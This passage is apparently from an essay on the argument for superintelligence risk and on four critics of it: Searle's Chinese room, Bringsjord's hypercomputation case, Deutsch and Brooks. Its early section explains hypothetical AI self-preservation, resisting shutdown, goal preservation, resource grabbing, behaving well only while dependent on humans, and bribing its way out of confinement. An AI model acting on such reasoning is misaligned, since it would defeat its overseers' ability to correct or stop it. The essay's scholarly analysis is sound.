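# Four skeptics of superintelligence risk: Searle, Bringsjord, Deutsch and Brooks, and the replies to them

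## The argument for superintelligence risk and the four critics

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excludes programs that beat people at only one thing, such as chess engines. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines could become superintelligent, perhaps quickly once they begin to design their own successors, and that this could be catastrophic for humanity.

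The philosopher John Searle, the logician Selmer Bringsjord, the physicist David Deutsch and the roboticist Rodney Brooks all reject that argument, but for different reasons, some of which contradict each other.

Two terms recur throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Such a machine could learn to keep a firm's accounts and then learn to diagnose skin diseases, without engineers rebuilding it. Deutsch uses the term more strictly, for a machine that creates explanations. The second term is large language model. This is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numerical settings, that engineers train to predict text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Developers usually train the network further so that it follows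 instructions and uses software tools. If asked for a chart, for example, it may write a short program and run it. The texts that built the case for danger predate today's language models and do not depend on that technology.

### The argument in five steps

The case for danger, or the risk argument for short, has a simple skeleton.

1. Machines can reach human-level ability.
2. They can go far beyond it.
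3. Improvement can feed on itself, because capable machines can design more capable ones.
4. The goals of a very capable system need not match ours.
5. A very capable system with mismatched goals would act against our interests and be hard to stop.

The core of the first three steps goes back to Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. I. J. Good, a British statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. In the same sentence he added the condition, which Gizmodo records but later writers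 often leave out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good was hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

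In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a much more cautious timeline than most enthusiasts gave at the time.

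Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a loss of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be close to a tautology. He thought the most likely defeater was unwillingness or active prevention. But when he put this to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not hold back, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

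Chalmers gives two reasons to accept step 1, human-level ability. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate such machines closely enough to reproduce what they do. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The argument doesn't depend on when this happens, and Chalmers admits that the field has a long history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one half.

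Step 2, going beyond the human level, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not yield more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be either, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible. If a learning algorithm produced a machine as able as a person, its makers could improve the algorithm or extend the training, and there is little reason to expect the gains to stop at the human level.

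In step 3 Good's reasoning does the work, and Chalmers lays it out as a mathematical induction. Let the first machine that is more intelligent than its creators build a successor that is better than itself by some fixed ratio, let that successor do the same, and so on. At a gain of 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The reasoning needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he names this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Speed can compound as well. Suppose that each generation takes two years of thinking to design the next, and that the next thinks twice as fast. Measured by the calendar, the generations then take two years, one year, six months, three months, and the series

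2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

puts infinitely many generations inside four years. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers says. What survives is the thought that the process might run quickly up to whatever the physical limits are, and that human brains are probably nowhere near them.

This third step matters less to the conclusion than its fame suggests. Steps 4 and 5 would still apply if people built superintelligence slowly, through decades of ordinary engineering. Feedback affects how much warning there would be and whether one system might become far more capable than the others.

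The argument so far doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to understand anything. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence only by the outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. A system that produces the scientific papers, battle plans and program code that a superintelligent being would produce will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom's 2014 book likewise takes no position on consciousness. Searle's objection has to overcome this stipulation about how intelligence is measured.

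### Why a capable machine might be a dangerous one

Step 4 is the claim that great intelligence need not bring good sense or kindness with it, though many people expect it to. The claim is usually supported by the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the thesis as the claim that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. (Two axes on a graph are orthogonal when a point can move along one without moving along the other.) He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could have any degree of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to compute digits of pi forever.

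The thesis goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone sets no goals. Immanuel Kant, however, held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings his sort of rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also be a morality explosion. Chalmers raises that possibility and leans towards Hume without claiming certainty. Bostrom tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being, a machine might be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. That seems right, but the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is. The likelihood depends on how well designers can specify what they want and build it in.

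Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks they will find this hard. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his reply to Brooks and others. The machine pursues an objective that a human designer supplied. Human values are very difficult to define, so the objective may leave out things that people care about. Russell adds that if a system can adjust *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may help a little. A heating controller whose only objective is a warm house will burn any amount of fuel, since the objective doesn't include the fuel bill. Russell compares the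 result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Step 5 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims. This claim is meant to explain why a merely odd goal, such as computing pi, would bring a machine into conflict with people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro popularized the idea with the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its makers take special precautions, such a robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need to value survival for its own sake. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that if the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on.

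Bostrom lists five convergent aims that a system with almost any long-range goal has reason to pursue: staying in operation, keeping its present goal from being altered, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and gaining resources. Giving the system a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep gathering resources to check that there are really 32 and that each meets the specification. Each further check is worth very little, but the machine has no reason to stop if nothing else is worth more to it. People matter to the machine's calculation because they might interfere and because they are made of usable matter.

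Bostrom attaches conditions to the argument that popular versions tend to omit. A system that has capable rivals, or lacks easy ways to turn raw matter into something useful, may have no reason to acquire every resource it can. A system that depends on human goodwill also has an instrumental reason to behave well while that dependence lasts. Bostrom doesn't find this reassuring, because a system whose goal was to compute digits of pi, for example, would stop behaving well once it could compute more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating with it.

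Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence to a sealed simulated world would almost certainly fail. A machine that has no effect on us is of no use to us, and information leaks out as soon as we observe what it does. An AI++ with some knowledge of human psychology could offer cures for disease, or an end to poverty, in return for access to the outside. He adds that confinement may well be worthwhile for the weaker systems that come first.

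I think the argument's weakest assumption is that a very capable machine would have goals in any settled sense.

Chalmers openly makes this a working assumption and grants that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism. He also discusses machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks and have no goals of their own. He expects these to be safer, but he thinks someone will eventually build machines that do have their own goals.

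### The four critics

John Searle (1932–2025) taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked on language and the mind. He died on September 17, 2025, according to *John Searle (1932-2025)*, a memoir by Kuhn (2025), a broadcaster who had often interviewed him. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) reports that he was 93 and that Berkeley removed his emeritus status in 2019 over sexual harassment allegations. His 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. He applied the idea to superintelligence in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book for the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that a computer has no beliefs or desires, so it cannot set out to destroy anybody.

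Selmer Bringsjord (born 1958) is a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. He makes his case in two papers from 2012. "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle" responds directly to Chalmers, while "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", written with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argues that believers rely on faith where they should have evidence. His logical objection concerns Turing-level machines, which can compute only what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. Bringsjord holds that human minds do more than that, and that no amount of self-improvement will take a Turing-level machine beyond this limit.

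David Deutsch (born 1953), a physicist at Oxford, helped found the theory of quantum computing in the 1980s. He sets out his view of minds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and of AI in the essays "Creative Blocks" (2012) and "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019). He argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create any explanation that can be created, so no machine could have a fundamentally more capable kind of mind. He thinks that an AGI would be a person like us, perhaps with a faster brain and a larger memory, and that nobody yet knows how to program one.

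Rodney Brooks (born 1954) is an Australian roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He responded to the alarm over Bostrom's book in a 2014 blog post, "Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat", and followed it in 2017 with "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". Since 2018 he has published dated predictions and scored their accuracy every year. He argues that people forecast AI badly because they see a machine do one task well and assume it has the general ability of a person who can do that task.

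| Critic | Steps he denies | Is a machine mind possible in principle? | Other dangers he sees in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | 4 and 5, since a computer has no goals of its own; also 1 and 2, if "ability" means real thought and not just performance | Yes, if the machine reproduces the causal powers of a brain; never by running a program alone | People can program machines to kill |
| Bringsjord | 2 and 3 for Turing-level machines; also 1, if "human-level" means the whole of human thought | Not in a Turing-level machine | Powerful autonomous robots without ethical controls that engineers can verify |
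| Deutsch | 2, except in speed and memory; 3, as a runaway process; and the idea behind 4 that great intelligence could serve a fixed, arbitrary goal | Yes; a suitable program would be a mind | Coercion of artificial people, who would have reason to rebel |
| Brooks | 1 to 3 on any timescale that calls for alarm now; 4 and 5 then lose their urgency | Yes, but a long way off | People who trust machines beyond their actual competence |

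The third column shows the sharpest conflict. Deutsch argues from physics that some program must have everything a mind has, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process to any accuracy and a brain is a physical process. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that the simulation would think, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. They cannot both be right, and each man's reassurance depends on the other being wrong. If a program could be a mind, then machines can have motives, and Searle loses his reason for calling them harmless. Deutsch expects to be able to reason with the machine as a person, which would be impossible if Searle is right that no program could be a mind.

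Bringsjord and Deutsch also disagree about whether human thought exceeds what a computer can do. Bringsjord's case depends on the claim that it does, and Deutsch's physics rules that out. Nobody can consistently hold all four positions, so the fact that four distinguished people reject the risk argument is weaker evidence against it than their number suggests. But their disagreement does little to support the argument, because one sound objection to step 1, 2, 4 or 5 would defeat it even if the other critics were mistaken.

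The objections also differ in what could refute them. Brooks has made claims about what machines will be able to do and when, so a machine with the general ability he thinks is far off would refute him. Searle's argument never depended on what computers fail to do, so no machine's performance would have refuted it.

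## Searle: a computer has no understanding and so no motives

Searle's reassurance about superintelligence rests on an argument he first made in 1980 against a much more modest claim. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader knows that he didn't eat it, even though this is never stated. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories.

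In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used the term strong AI for the view that a computer with the right program has a mind in the same sense that a person does. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not object to.

### The Chinese room

Searle asks us to imagine him locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to symbols in the first. He can apply the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. They then hand him a third batch, with more rules for choosing which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (Schank's word for stored knowledge about restaurants and the like), the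 second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and from outside his answers to those look equally good. But he understands the English and not the Chinese, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, no other computer understands Chinese just by running it.

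Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well still. But he says a computer, like his car, understands nothing. He thinks people say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, so people describe them in the words they use for themselves.

### The numbered argument

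Ten years later, in the *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle reduced the argument to numbered premises, which he called axioms. Here "syntax" means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols mean.

- **Axiom 1.** Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
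- **Axiom 3.** Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
- **Conclusion 1.** Programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The first axiom describes how computers work. A typical rule in Alan Turing's original theory of computation is to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. A machine can follow that rule whatever the 0 stands for, and engineers can build the machine out of anything that can carry the symbols. Searle suggests old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. The second axiom is that thoughts are about things. When Searle thinks about an election, the words in his head are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

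Most of the dispute is about the third axiom. The room is meant to illustrate it, but Searle regards it as a truth of logic and also argues for it another way. Suppose that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle thinks nothing in the symbols themselves could make one reading more correct than another. In practice nearly all the rival readings would be very contrived, since a fluent conversation about favourite colours is unlikely to decode into a sensible game of chess. Searle's argument requires only that such readings be possible, but a critic can fairly reply that a close fit between symbols and subject matter is part of what meaning is.

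Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says that people are biological machines and that they think. He adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Similarly, an electric engine must deliver at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, though it works in a different way. For all anyone knows, an artificial brain could be made of silicon or vacuum tubes. In 1980 he compared the question of whether other materials could produce a mind to whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll, and allowed that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff.

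### Replies from Berkeley, Yale and MIT

Searle presented the example to AI researchers before he published it, and noted where each reply came from. He heard the systems reply at Berkeley. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but point out that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. They say the whole system understands, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does.

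Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since at some level of description it processes information.

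This rejoinder is weaker than Searle thought. He infers from the man's ignorance that nothing inside the man understands, but a process can go on in someone's head without his having access to it. Searle's account of what the Chinese subsystem "knows" also describes what the English-speaking man can see of it, and the two sides disagree about whether that shows what the subsystem understands. Searle accuses the systems reply of begging the question. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, writing in the same issue of *Scientific American*, accused him of the same thing. Both charges are partly fair. Searle has shown that good answers don't prove that the system understands, but he hasn't shown that it doesn't.

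The Churchlands argue by analogy that symbol manipulation might produce meaning even if it isn't obvious how. Somebody who waves a bar magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that science could discover, whereas 0s and 1s, considered purely as symbols, have no effect except to bring about the program's next step.

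Searle denies, on similar grounds, that neural networks escape his argument. A single processor can perform, one step at a time, any computation that many units can perform in parallel. He also replaces the room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and each do the job of one node in the network. His argument therefore covers today's language models, whatever researchers find that they represent internally.

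The robot reply, which came from Yale, is that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs could see hamburgers and pick them up, so its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who thinks the camera and limbs are needed has admitted that symbol manipulation is not enough.

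That observation is correct, but it does not rule out a robot that understands Chinese. If connections to the world supply meaning, a robot might understand Chinese even though Searle's first conclusion is true. To rule this out, Searle again relies on the man inside, who does not know about the camera. But the man's ignorance shows that the robot lacks understanding only if the systems reply has already failed.

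Researchers at Berkeley and MIT offered the brain simulator reply. Suppose that the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that she does. Searle responds by having the man operate a set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse. The man looks up which taps to turn, and once he has turned the right ones, a Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters about them, their power to cause mental states.

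Chalmers takes the opposite view in his 2010 paper on the singularity. He holds that a system which copies the brain's internal computational structure, and not only its outputs, would also copy the important inner aspects of the mind. He and Searle disagree about whether a mind depends on the pattern of activity in a brain or on something in the biology. The water pipes example makes the first answer look silly, but it doesn't settle the question, because describing a brain as three pounds of wet cells exchanging salts can also make it seem silly that a brain understands anything.

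Philosophers still disagree about Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that well over 100 articles on the thought experiment had been published by the mid-1990s. It also records the computer scientist Pat Hayes's joke definition of cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. Searle's point that producing the right answers isn't enough to give a program a mind has held up better than his claim that no machine could acquire a mind through the way it computes.

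### Simulated digestion and borrowed arithmetic

Searle's answer to the brain simulator depends on the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it. Duplicating a process requires reproducing its effects. A perfect computer model of digestion will not digest a pizza, and a model of burning petrol will not move a car.

In 2014 he illustrated this with the artificial heart, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017). Computer models helped engineers design artificial hearts, but the models didn't pump blood. An artificial heart does, and it contains no muscle tissue, so duplicating what a heart does doesn't require the original material. Searle says an artificial brain would have to cause consciousness the way an artificial heart pumps blood. He admits nobody yet knows how much of the brain's particular biochemistry this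 would take.

Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), objected that even an artificial heart duplicates only part of the original. It cannot skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. Surgeons accept it because they know its job is to pump blood. There is no comparable agreement about which of a neuron's many effects a thinking machine would need to reproduce.

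A more familiar objection is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and thinking may be more like calculating than like digesting. Searle replies that a machine doesn't really calculate either. He divides the features of the world into two kinds. Observer-independent features, such as mountains and molecules, would exist whatever anybody thought. Observer-relative features, such as money and marriage, exist only because people take certain attitudes. A banknote really is money, but only because people treat it as money.

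When Searle adds 2 and 2 in his head, the addition is an observer-independent fact about him. When his pocket calculator does the sum, the changes in its circuits are just as real, but he holds that they count as addition only because people interpret them that way. He notes that in Turing's day "computer" meant a person who did calculations. People later gave the name to machines, which in his view do not themselves calculate.

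This argument goes further than the Chinese room. There Searle assumed that the man was manipulating symbols and denied only that they meant anything to him. Now he claims that a machine's states are symbols only if somebody treats them as symbols. One worry is that an observer who was inventive enough could then interpret a wall as running a word processor. Preston reports in a conference paper on this argument that Searle allows for a stricter definition of computation, with causal conditions that would exclude such cases. Searle insists that the deeper problem would remain, because something is a symbol only for somebody who uses it as one.

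Searle's favourite illustration was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He discussed it in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted that computers would soon vastly exceed human intelligence. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It followed the possible moves and replies to twelve levels, and in some positions looked as far as forty moves ahead. It scored each final position using a formula with some 8,000 factors, such as the loss of a queen or the freedom of the pieces to move. It used those scores to calculate values for the earlier positions, and chose the move that led to the highest value.

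Searle says that Kasparov was looking at a board, making plans and no doubt worrying about the match, while Deep Blue did none of these things. Its symbols could as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In his chess version of the Chinese room, a man who has never heard of chess looks up meaningless symbols in a rule book and passes back others, and people outside admire his game. Searle thinks the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and that a computer that wins at chess matters no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody can tackle would matter to American football.

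The remark about engineers is out of date. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, points out that later chess programs adjust their own scoring by playing against themselves, and find strategies their programmers didn't foresee. But Searle's claim about the symbols doesn't depend on how the scores are set. In the same review he accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about the growth of computing power, because he thought no increase in power was relevant to whether a machine has a mind.

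### The 2014 review of Bostrom

Searle applied these arguments to superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know", in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. The article reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford.

Searle argues against Bostrom that computers are not conscious, and that without consciousness a machine has no real beliefs or desires, only states that people describe in those terms. Without real desires it cannot have a malicious motive, so Searle sees no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves". He limits this claim to machines acting on their own, because he finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognize. In a passage quoted by MIRI, he says that superintelligent machines would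 literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

Searle considers the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough, and agrees that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, drive a car or win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But he argues that people who fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence have something to fear only if the motive is real. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom, Russell and MIRI say much the same.

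Even before that reply comes into play, two links in the chain need more support than the Chinese room can give them.

The Chinese room argument is about programs, but the review makes a claim about machines, and a superintelligent computer would be a physical object as well as a running program. In 1990 Searle conceded that it was logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness, as his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, but he dismissed the idea as scientifically out of the question. In 1999 he said that he couldn't prove that a computer wasn't conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair, but that neurobiology ruled out consciousness in both. He may well be right about the computers he owned. But this is a judgement about biology, and Searle says that biologists don't yet know what in the brain produces consciousness. If the Chinese room argument is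 sound, it shows that a program alone could not give a machine desires, but not that the machine has none.

The step from consciousness to desire also needs its own premise, because a desire can exist while nobody is feeling it. A woman in a dreamless sleep still wants to finish her degree. Searle answers that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which New Savanna also quotes, he calls it incoherent to suppose that people unconsciously follow rules that could never become conscious. He acknowledges that cognitive scientists and linguists suppose this, for instance when they explain how speakers form grammatical sentences. A reader who agrees with them can accept the whole Chinese room argument and still think that a machine without consciousness might have goals.

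Searle's review does little to close these gaps. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, complained that Searle draws a conclusion about every possible computer from comparing a human being with a spell-checker on a laptop. Nobody had denied what the comparison does show, that some useful programs have no psychology.

### Floridi's protest

Floridi, not Bostrom, disputed the review in print. In a letter that The New York Review of Books published with Searle's answer, he called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". Floridi's book describes four revolutions in how people see themselves. Copernicus removed them from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the animal kingdom, and Freud from full command of their own reason. In the fourth, people lose their special place in the world of information. Floridi says that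 he credits this revolution to Turing, and that Searle wrongly credits it to Floridi himself. He also says he claims only that people now conceive of the world as made of information, not that the world in itself is.

Searle stood by the review. He quoted Floridi's sentence "what is real is informational and what is informational is real" and asked whether Floridi now wished to deny it. If the claim is only about how people conceive of the world, he said, it is trivial, because every conception of anything carries information. He found nothing in Turing that resembled Floridi's views. He repeated that information exists either in conscious minds or, in a derivative way, in books and computers that conscious minds can interpret. The quotation favors Searle's account of what Floridi had written, although it comes from a passage that Floridi had hedged with "maximally" and "in this case, the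 suggestion is".

In his letter, Floridi also objects that the division into observer-independent and observer-relative leaves out facts that consist in a relation between two things. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, and sand is never food. Floridi thinks the information in a train timetable is relational in the same way. If he is right, a computer's states might carry information because of how they are connected to the world and to the rest of the machine, without anybody needing to interpret them. Searle's published answer doesn't mention the food example.

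Neither Searle nor Floridi mentioned Bostrom in their exchange, and they did not disagree about whether present machines think. Floridi wrote that digital systems cannot think or know, and described smart devices as no cleverer than a toaster. *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit*, in the Norwegian paper Ny Tid, reports on a conference where both men spoke. Searle said that intelligent machines have "absolutely zero" intelligence. The two agreed that people could in principle build a conscious machine one day, but would first have to understand how the brain produces consciousness.

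## Bringsjord: the case for a singularity fails as logic and as evidence

Selmer Bringsjord agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he says he has only tried to make Searle's argument more precise. But his two arguments against the singularity, one from the mathematics of computation and one from the theory of knowledge, don't depend on whether computers can understand or be conscious.

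### The halting problem

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can compute any function that a laptop can. Bringsjord uses the label M2 for machines at this level and M3 for machines capable of hypercomputation, which means computing something no Turing machine can.

The standard example of a task that no M2 machine can do is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since 1742, is that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but somebody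 who watches it run for a thousand years still won't know whether it will stop.

Suppose a program H solved the halting problem. A programmer could then use H in another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. Given its own text, D therefore does the opposite of H's answer. H is wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem.

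This proof doesn't rule out an M3 machine that could do the job. Such a machine might take one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and could then report whether the Goldbach program had ever stopped. The mathematicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis worked out a precise theory of machines that continue after infinitely many steps, but nobody knows how to build one. A quantum computer would not be one because, as Bringsjord says in Mind Matters, quantum computers may make infeasible problems feasible but can't solve impossible ones.

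### Two claims about people and machines

Bringsjord's "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle" was one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's 2010 article. In his reply, Chalmers counts seven wholehearted skeptics and says Bringsjord was one of only three who engaged with his arguments in detail.

Bringsjord's main argument, as Chalmers summarizes it, is that an M2 machine can never create an M3 machine. A series of machines that starts with ordinary AI therefore stays in M2 through every generation and never reaches AI++, Chalmers's term for superintelligence. Bringsjord also argues that people are in M3 while AI can only be in M2, so AI cannot even reach the human level.

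In Mind Matters, Bringsjord calls the singularity "a mathematical impossibility". He argues that if a machine could escape the limits of its class by creating a better machine, theorems about those limits would mean nothing. Believers in the singularity can then appeal only to speed, and he thinks speed has little to do with intelligence, since nobody thinks less of Proust for sometimes taking a long time over a sentence.

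Part of this is right. A program cannot get around the halting problem by writing another program and running it, because the two together are just a longer program. But the theorems limit what a machine can compute with its own resources, not what it can design for somebody else to build. A device that can only print one fixed list of symbols could print the complete design of a Turing machine, which is far more powerful. Likewise, a Turing machine could print the rule table of one of Hamkins and Lewis's infinite machines, though it could not carry out all of those rules itself.

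### Why put people in M3?

The best-known argument that minds exceed machines uses a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statement of arithmetic does not follow from it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so can do something that the corresponding machine cannot. The usual objection is that the mathematician sees only that the statement is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that too.

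Bringsjord thinks Penrose reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning. In Mind Matters he sides with the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who pointed out that Gödel's theorem applies only under certain restrictions. Proofs must be finite, for example, and there must be a mechanical way to tell whether something is an axiom. Bringsjord sees no reason to think these restrictions apply to the human mind.

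His own reasons also draw partly on Gödel. Mathematicians reason about infinite sets and infinities of different sizes. Bringsjord concludes that no algorithm could do this, because an algorithm and each of its parts are finite. Gödel expected that mathematicians would have to invent new axioms to deal with sets too large for the present ones, and Bringsjord thinks that no algorithm could do this either. He challenges anyone who disagrees to produce the algorithm. He also mentions "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds", a technical paper in which he and Konstantine Arkoudas argue, in outline, that human minds hypercompute because it is mathematically possible for them to do so.

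These reasons are weak. A finite proof can be about an infinite set. Georg Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers fits in a paragraph, and computers can check a formal version of it line by line. Nobody has written down a rule for inventing good axioms, but that doesn't show that none exists. The challenge to produce an algorithm is also weaker now that AI systems have begun to contribute to research mathematics. The modal argument seems to work equally well in reverse. If it is possible that minds are Turing machines, the same style of reasoning would show that they are.

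Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) as a draft of his side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument has been generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is not computable.

### Chalmers's four answers

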